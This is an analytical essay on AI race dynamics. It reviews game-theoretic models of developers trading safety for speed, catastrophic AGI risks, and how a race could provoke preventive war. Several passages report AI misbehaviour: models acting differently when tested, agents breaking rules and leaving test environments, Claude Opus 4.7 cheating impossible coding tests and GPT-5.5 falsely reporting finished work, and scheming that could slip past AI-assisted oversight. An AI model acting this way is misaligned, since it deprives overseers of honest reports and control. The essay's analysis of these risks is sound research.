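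The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, the team that skimps most on safety wins, and the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes precautions. If μ is large, the more capable team can be careful and still usually win. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, except perhaps by steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little reward.

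### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues solved the same game for teams with less information. In a race between two teams, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). A team that doesn't know even its own capability chooses μ/(2e). Both safety levels are capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for a few values.

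| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but the cut would make any victory more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but they can win only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. When teams also know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races, which become rare much more slowly. Open information is therefore the most dangerous condition when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. When both are low, it is safer than each team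 knowing only its own capability.

The assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. It is a poor description of companies that publish test scores for each new model and expect AGI within a few years.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

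The teams' recklessness might seem to result from the model's assumption that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which means a team with maximum enmity has nothing to lose by taking risks. Teams would probably be more careful if they thought a disaster was far worse than defeat.

### Small prizes and large disasters

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn models a race in which each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but may push it past an unknown threshold at which it destroys everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends on the least careful developer, whether or not that developer would have won. Catastrophe has a payoff of −1, losing without a catastrophe has a payoff of 0, and winning has a payoff of π, which can be arbitrarily small.

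Suppose that two developers are evenly matched, that the benefit of winning is a twentieth as large as the harm from catastrophe, and that whoever has the looser restrictions is sure to win. By accepting one more percentage point of risk, a developer raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If the harm from catastrophe counts as 1, this step initially adds 0.025 in expected benefit and about 0.01 in expected harm. The other developer then does the same, which makes the odds even again at a higher risk, and both have the same reason to take another step. They would go on until the chance of catastrophe was about 58%.

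Real competitions are less clear-cut, and Polborn uses a number, α, for how strongly a technological advantage affects the result. For a given level of restrictions to be an equilibrium among N developers, it has to satisfy

α × (N − 1)π / [N(N + π)] ≤ ε.

The right side, ε, is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when developers loosen their restrictions by 1%. If α is high enough, no level of restraint satisfies the condition, however small the prize. The condition depends only on the π of the developer that most wants to win. In any equilibrium where developers don't randomize, they all choose the same restrictions, so the cautious ones can be no stricter than that developer will accept. A warning that persuades every other company may therefore leave the restrictions unchanged.

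Mutual recklessness is always an equilibrium in this model, because a developer that tightens its restrictions alone gives up its chance of winning without lowering the risk. Safer equilibria may also exist if α is not too high. Polborn notes that developers could reach the best of these by moving one after another instead of all at once.

In this model, a single developer would be more careful than two. By the condition above, adding competitors beyond two reduces recklessness only if π is less than 1, meaning that the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. Two is then the most dangerous number of developers, because in a more crowded field a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. If the benefit of winning is larger than the harm, three developers are more dangerous than two.

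### The number of firms and their resources

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a model with nearly the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

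Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it. Firms race even when it is negative because those outside the market would also suffer the catastrophe, so they may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

Suppose AGI is worth 10 to a firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Building AGI is then worth −2 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But a firm whose rival builds AGI gets −6, because it shares the risk and gets none of the benefit, so it would rather be the one to build it. Each firm can therefore truthfully tell the public that AGI is a bad bet and still spend billions on it.

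Additional resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, they make the eventual AGI safer because firms have room to pursue safety alongside speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. This complicates the common proposal to limit developers' access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. A limit would always delay AGI, but in an industry with few firms it might make the eventual AGI more dangerous.

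Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms, regulating resources, helping firms make binding commitments, and entering the race with a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. Commitments work because a firm that convinces its competitors it will go slowly gives them less reason to hurry, and all of them may end up better off. A public project that put safety first would have a similar effect on private developers. Dziuda favors having the government limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

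These remedies fit companies better than countries, because two AI firms can merge with a government's approval but the United States and China cannot. A foreign rival might also mistake a careful public project for the Manhattan Project-style program that the US-China commission wanted. Having fewer firms would also leave control of AGI with fewer people, which adds to the domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

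The number of competitors alone would be a poor basis for merger policy. In the 2025 model, extra rivals reduce the reward for recklessness. In the 2026 model, they divide a fixed stock of resources, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, their effect depends on what each developer knows. The only result common to all three is that a developer with no rivals is safer than one with a close competitor.

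### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that set-up, with two states as the competitors, but allow for luck. A state's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores. The formula is the same one Roussel and colleagues use in their model of a moratorium, except that it replaces technological uncertainty, σ, with its inverse, m, the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, each state has an equal chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance approaches 100%.

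Whether a state benefits from reducing safety depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. Two equally capable states that begin with complete safety and regard losing as worthless can each expect a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety level to 0.9 when m is 1, its chance of winning rises only to 52% and its expected payoff falls to 0.47. When m is 10, the same reduction raises its chance of winning to 73% and its expected payoff to 0.66. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states have no information about each other, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero. When states have full information, the proof covers only the extremes, though simulations with reasonable values show a similar rise.

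They agree with the older model that enmity never makes states safer and that ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. Their results for openly known capabilities match those of Armstrong and colleagues when decisiveness is unlimited, but the two groups disagree about whether open information is dangerous in less decisive races. A state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and when luck matters, even close rivals gain too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, open information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that. The added danger can be small, though. For the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe the limit of unlimited decisiveness, put the chance of disaster at about 49% with either open or private information.

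A long lead may not be safe either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, and reaches a similar conclusion. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. The United States and China may not meet those conditions, so Aschenbrenner's two-year lead could make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less so.

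In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice several companies test and release powerful AI systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions count. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own. Each chooses 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, provided that level was below the maximum. This figure assumes that both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities.

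They also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They expect democracies to mind more than autocracies do, but a democracy would still choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. As in Polborn's model, the cautious side adjusts to the reckless one.

### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with weapons and space programs. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. If Soviet leaders had revealed how few missiles they had, the buildup might not have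 happened.

Openness had the reverse effect when the rivals were close. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had not treated the American program as urgent, but he then made it a priority. The United States put a satellite in orbit four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its neighbors.

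As officials grew more certain that an atomic bomb would work, they spent more on it and kept more of the research secret. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident that a bomb would work and could forecast how long it would take. The physicist Edward Teller, who feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, urged delay so that his colleagues could do more calculations. They found that ignition was very unlikely but were still worried when the United States carried out the first test in 1945.

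These cases are suggestive, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate a theory, and most of them are about speed or numbers of weapons. A country can build more missiles without skipping safety checks. The bomb project is the closest parallel, but the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom they cite, observed that it went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. This suggests that something other than fear of a rival kept the project hurrying, even if that fear may have started it.

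If growing certainty makes a race more dangerous, the AI race has probably become more dangerous since 2023. That year, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid, certain progress, because states that believe a race is decisive will cut back on safety even if that belief is wrong. Several leading executives now expect AGI within a few years. Companies and governments that believe them, rightly or not, have more reason to think a small advantage will decide the result.

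### Finding out that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the effects of knowing whether a rival is still racing, as distinct from knowing how capable it is. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. Until both have stopped, a disaster that ends all profits could happen at any moment, with a risk that depends on the more advanced firm.

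If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race goes. The firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, but they can stop much later. In one of their examples, two firms that split the market evenly whatever they do will stop where a monopolist would, which works out to a 22% total risk of disaster. If market shares depend moderately on who is ahead, there is an equilibrium in which the firms continue until the total risk reaches 78%.

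A firm that stops unnoticed loses ground while its rival continues to create danger. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may therefore race until disaster is certain. If they learn quickly enough, and under some further conditions on profits, the race stops in every equilibrium. But each firm would still prefer to stop second, so the race goes past the limit it would have without a delay, by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

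Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong, both race to ruin. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects. If it is weak, two rational firms will very probably stop. When suspicion is moderate, faster detection does not always help. It lets a firm show its rival that it has stopped, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the rival to stop first, which can break up an agreement to stop together.

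### What companies have said and done

The heads of AI companies describe a situation much like the one in these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer a pause but that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to have. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind kept building more capable systems after signing a 2023 statement, cited by Roussel and colleagues, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

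By September 2026 several of these executives were backing a coordinated slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris in June that a firm may support rules for the whole industry because common limits relieve the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. That explanation makes the executives' position coherent, but it does not prove they are sincere. A company near the front might also like rules that preserve the current order, and it risks little by offering to stop if everyone else does.

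A company's conduct is better evidence than its statements. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its alignment team, which it later disbanded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report that OpenAI never kept the promise. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this same choice about how to divide a scarce resource. The broken promise fits their account, but a company short of chips might also have broken it to serve paying customers, even without a rival.

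AI companies face real commercial pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier AI companies as racing aggressively for shares of a growing market, and says their leaders speak of AGI in existential terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It adds that countries may face the same trade-off if they think others are not taking comparable precautions.

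Yet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence of how well these work in the long run. Such voluntary adoption is hard to reconcile with the bleakest equilibria, in which nobody takes any precautions. Some safeguards may barely slow development, and some may help to sell the product. Companies may also be showing restraint in the hope that competitors will follow, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend. But the precautions a company takes when it has time to spare are weak evidence of what it would do with a competitor a month behind, which is when Armstrong and colleagues would expect it to drop them.

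## Catastrophes that faster development makes likelier

A developer could take every technical precaution and still help cause a catastrophe, because AI that does exactly what its owner wants can be dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their first argument against racing on this point. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm, and they identify five such risks in developing AGI.

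### Why alignment removes only one risk

The best known of the five is takeover by misaligned AI. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behavior they want, but as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same behavior, and developers mostly don't know which one a system has learned. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result. Even without being hostile, a system with the wrong goal might take power and resources from people who need them, because these help with nearly any goal. Rendall and colleagues see an early sign of the problem in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents knowingly broke their rules and left their test environments.

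The other four risks exist even if every AI system obeys its owner. Someone who controls AGI could use it to dominate the world. A state that expects AGI to make its rival much stronger could start a preventive war while it still has a chance of winning. Rapid change could cause a series of disruptions, each weakening governments and markets before the next arrives, until they break down permanently. People could also gradually give up power to AI. Firms that leave their decisions to AI may outcompete firms that don't, and if armies and ministries follow, human wishes may eventually stop having much effect on how society runs, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

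Solving alignment would prevent a takeover but leave these four dangers in place. Aligned AGI might help people deal with them, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, but it would also be a more dependable tool for a would-be dictator. The solution might not last either, because methods that worked on the first AGI might fail on more powerful successors. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success would make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led people to treat deterrence as permanent.

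### How the risks add up

Suppose each of the five risks independently has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%. Solving alignment would remove the risk of takeover but lower the total only to about 11.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government that considered only takeover could underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly five.

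Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the five risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one risk gives little reason to reject the others. The risks could still share a cause, such as governments that handle AI badly. The table keeps each risk at 3% and changes only how the risks are related.

| Relation between the risks | Chance of any catastrophe | Chance if alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
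| No two ever occur together | 15% | 12% |
| Independent | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| A shared cause has a 10% chance and makes each risk 30% likely | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| All occur together or not at all | 3% | 3% |

Positive correlation lowers the total risk, because several catastrophes would occur in the same futures. It also makes alignment less useful, since a world that escaped a takeover would often suffer another catastrophe anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think some of the risks may be negatively correlated, because evidence against a takeover by misaligned AGI may make misuse more likely. If solving alignment raised the chance of misuse from 3% to 5%, the total risk would fall only from 14.1% to 13.3%.

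Misuse could be given somewhat less weight than the other risks on their list, because as they describe it, it requires AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and they later doubt that it would. That doubt is a weaker reason to discount preventive war, which a government could start if it only believed that its rival was about to gain such an advantage.

These risks also count against racing only if racing makes them worse. Suppose it raises each from 3% to 4%. The total risk then rises by 4.3 percentage points, from 14.1% to 18.5%. If somebody has solved alignment, it still rises by 3.6 points, from 11.5% to 15.1%, so most of the added risk remains. The link with speed is clearest for accumulating disruption, since societies recover better from shocks that are further apart. It is weakest for the gradual transfer of power, because companies would still gain by handing decisions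 to AI in a slower world, and extra years would help only if somebody used them to set limits.

### Misuse by the winner

Aschenbrenner fears a dictator who no longer needs soldiers or police, and one could also emerge in the country that wins the race. In the United States, the threat Katzke and Futerman warn about could come from one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Any of them would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals.

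Alignment in the usual sense does not protect anyone from the people who run the system. Katzke and Futerman think that an ASI, like a soldier who ought to refuse an illegal order, would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, which is a problem for political philosophy as well as engineering. Someone would still have to choose the principles, and if they chose badly, a system that can refuse its operators would be harder to correct.

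States racing to build artificial superintelligence would work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in who controlled it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that if AI replaces most human researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities. An automated project might also have almost no one who could refuse to cooperate or alert the press, unlike a project with thousands of staff.

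In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. When not asked to assume rapid progress, the median expert expected little change. Experts who gave higher probabilities cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, which a government could use without being first to AGI. An expert in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 24 AI risks, described the concentration of power as "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

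Proponents who want a long lead for the sake of safety face a trade-off, because that lead would also give the winner the best opportunity to abuse its power, while a close race would leave someone able to resist.

### Why laws and treaties may come too late

Most of these dangers need political solutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, and an agreement between the United States and China that gives the loser of a race less reason to start a war. Progress in machine learning would not be enough for either. Legislatures need time to deliberate, and the public needs information to take part. A race leaves less of both, because developers move fast and hide their ideas from competitors. So even if slowing AI slowed alignment research equally, it would still give governments more time.

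AI could speed up some of this political work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting could help institutions adapt, and that rapid progress might push governments to act, though perhaps with rules that are too broad or unenforceable. But slow analysis and drafting are rarely the main obstacles to a treaty between rivals. The parties have to trust each other or find some substitute for trust, which faster drafting does little to provide.

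Governments can also act quickly when they want to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it came much faster than new legislation would have. Such a directive can come quickly because it needs no public debate, but that lack of debate also makes it a poor substitute for a law.

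Extra time doesn't guarantee better preparation, because governments may do nothing until something goes wrong. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. If they are right, the speed of development would still matter, because governments would need enough time after a smaller disaster to make those rules before a larger one.

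### A model of safety and speed

Technical safety also depends on time, though proponents of racing dispute how much. Carlsmith (2025) offers a simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed so far, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier within the range. Safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation tracks both. Capability restraint, the ability to stop, slow or steer development when it becomes unsafe, keeps the frontier from moving beyond the range.

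Suppose the frontier is at level 10 and rises by 1 a month, while the safety range is at 12 and rises by 0.5. They meet after four months at level 14, and any development beyond that is unsafe. The table shows what happens if racing doubles the frontier's speed.

| Situation | Frontier's rise per month | Safety range's rise per month | They meet at level | Months until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
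| No race | 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 4 |
| Race, safety research at the same speed | 2 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Race, safety research 50% faster | 2 | 0.75 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| Race, safety research twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Race, safety research half as fast | 2 | 0.25 | 12.3 | 1.1 |

If r is the safety range's speed divided by the frontier's, they meet at level 10 + 2/(1 − r). How far a developer can safely go therefore depends only on r, so racing does no harm by this measure if it speeds up safety research and capabilities by the same factor. But if both speeds double, the two meet after two months instead of four, and governments have half as long to prepare.

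Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect safety research to fall behind. If development is twice as fast, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long. Researchers have less time to study and use it before a more powerful one replaces it, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. Proponents of racing can reply that better models let researchers learn more each month. If safety research depended entirely on better models, racing would not change the meeting point, and a pause would achieve nothing because the safety range would stop growing when the frontier stopped advancing.

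If safety research can continue during a pause, restraint becomes essential. Suppose superintelligence is at level 20. The safety range, growing by 0.5 levels a month, takes 16 months to reach that level. The frontier takes ten months without a race and five with one, so a developer would have to pause for at least six months without a race, or 11 with one, for the safety range to catch up.

A developer that can't pause also benefits less from existing safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much of this research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of progress, and audits that look for hidden goals. These are of little use to a company that would release the model whatever the results. Other methods are meant to prevent harm even if the AI is misaligned, but they work only up to a certain level of capability.

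Katzke and Futerman argue that if an ASI would give a decisive advantage, as the race presumes, then losing control of it is more likely. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene. Control methods might not work after such a jump, and there would be very little time to develop new ones.

Carlsmith calls his model a toy model because capability is not really a single number and safety is a matter of probability. He also begins with one developer, but a careful company gets little protection from staying within its own safety range if a competitor ignores its own. Companies can, however, extend each other's range by sharing safety research.

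The model also treats the two speeds as independent, which they may not be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could slow capabilities, because developers can't use unsafe or uncontrollable systems effectively to automate research. This would naturally slow a race, but only when developers notice the problems.

### Can AI speed up safety research enough?

AI agents can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they reduced ten known failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. This is evidence for the proponents' reply. But public benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten failures, and according to the paper, the results may not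 carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiments also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why the remaining work may be harder to automate. Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, but alignment researchers can't put a dangerous AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much it proves. People often make such judgments badly, so human approval is an unreliable signal for training AI to make them.

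Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps estimate whether the next is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. If the estimated risk is low enough, developers deploy the next generation, which then helps assess its successor. The estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

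Models current in the spring of 2026 made related errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they expect this to become harder as tasks become more difficult. In Carlsmith's terms, a developer could overestimate its safety range. It would then exceed that range without knowing, and would see no reason to pause even if it were able to.

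This dispute depends on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research, and nobody has good measurements of that. Chan and colleagues thought safety might be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, but in March 2026 they found little data on whether AI helped safety teams more or less than other teams. They recommended that companies start collecting it, for instance through staff surveys and trials that compare people working with and without AI. For now, it seems most likely that AI speeds up safety research, but by less than it speeds up capabilities research. If so, a race would lower the level of AI that a developer could safely reach.

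### What experts estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly, and 5% and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

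This fivefold difference doesn't measure the effect of racing. The survey compared two versions of 2030, one where AI is a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. They differ in how powerful AI is as well as how quickly it got there, and progress might be slow just because the technology proved difficult. The question also covered every kind of AI catastrophe, but left out a loss of control in which most people survived.

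Surveys of AI researchers come closer to measuring the risk of losing control of AI. AI Impacts' 2023 survey randomly assigned its 2,778 respondents to different versions of a question about the risk from AI, according to its *FAQ*. The median was 5% or 10% on all three versions, so its approximate size doesn't depend on a single wording. But in an earlier round, the median was 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment because humans failed to control AI, and only 5% for the same outcomes from AI in general. Both can't be right, because the general risk includes the specific one. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably chose round numbers without working through the possibilities.

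Other estimates vary far more. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said at least 99%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

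Estimates of catastrophic risk can depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In the MIT study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. But the categories probably overlap, and a loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, as MIT Sloan explains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold of 100 million deaths is far higher, so these estimates can't be used in their five-risk argument.

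A government deciding whether to race needs to know how much its own racing would add to the risk, but none of these surveys asked about that.

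## How an AI race could lead to war

Among the catastrophes that a race could bring closer is a war that one side starts to stop the other from pulling far ahead.

### Why a weakening state might attack first

War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may fail even when neither has misjudged the other. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honor the settlement once it has the strength to break it. Its rival may therefore start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to face a much stronger opponent later.

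Suppose two states are quarreling over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. The first state has a 60% chance of winning, so it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, while its rival can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose the rival will soon have AGI, which would cut the first state's chance of winning to 10%. The rival could then expect 80 from a war, so it would never leave the first state more than 20. Even if the rival sincerely promises today to leave 55, nothing would enforce that promise once it has AGI. The first state therefore attacks now, because it can expect 50 from a war and at most 20 if it waits.

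In general, attacking is worthwhile when the expected shift in power is worth more than both sides' combined losses from war, here 50 versus 20. The example assumes that nearly all the value lies in the future, so the rival can't prevent war by making concessions in advance. Nuclear weapons change the result by increasing the losses. If the first state would lose 100 to retaliation, fighting now is worth −40, and it does better to wait even if its rival later takes everything. It would attack only if it expected something worse than losing the whole stake, such as its own destruction.

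### What its leaders would have to believe

Katzke and Futerman apply this logic to ASI. They argue that if ASI would break nuclear deterrence, a state should treat a rival's attempt to build it as a threat to its own survival. A state could then race without risking war only if its rivals did not understand what ASI could do, could not see the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals are unlikely to misunderstand what ASI could do, because American executives publish their hopes for it. Amodei, for example, has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A project large enough to build ASI would also be hard to hide. The remaining possibility is that rivals expect to win, which would mean a close race, and developers have the most reason to cut safety when a race is close.

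Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might try a limited strike instead of all-out war, hitting data centers or chip plants with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons and hoping that the victim would not respond with its whole arsenal. Data centers have already been attacked in war. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

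A rough calculation shows which beliefs matter. Let k be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and e the chance that the attack would grow into nuclear war. If L is the loss from the rival's dominance and N the loss from nuclear war, and other costs are small, attacking lowers the expected loss when

e × N < k × s × L.

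A leader who puts k at 50% and s at 60%, and who considers the rival's dominance half as bad as nuclear war, should attack if e is below 15%. If k is only 5%, e would have to be below 1.5%. For a leader who considers dominance as bad as nuclear war, these thresholds double to 30% and 3%.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine similar variables in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A retitled version of their paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting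 benefit from being first. The case for racing rests largely on the same assumptions, so a government that accepts them as a reason to race has also accepted most of the reasons for a preventive attack.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows that it works and may have better means of attack. The finding would also complicate Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build superintelligence first, because an American government that succeeded might be tempted to attack China to keep its monopoly.

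There are good reasons to doubt that leaders would hold all the necessary beliefs at once. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war to stop a research program that seems harmless. In the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get to AGI first, since it could copy the results and try to put them to use faster. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to steal.

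But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept such a risk again, particularly if its rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A leader's estimate of k could then jump from 5% to 50% within weeks, leaving very little time for diplomacy.

States can make an attack less tempting by lowering its chance of success. Clark reports that the RAND authors recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to put resilience ahead of winning the race. Greater resilience would help whoever turned out to be leading, but a rival considering an attack would have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

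### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

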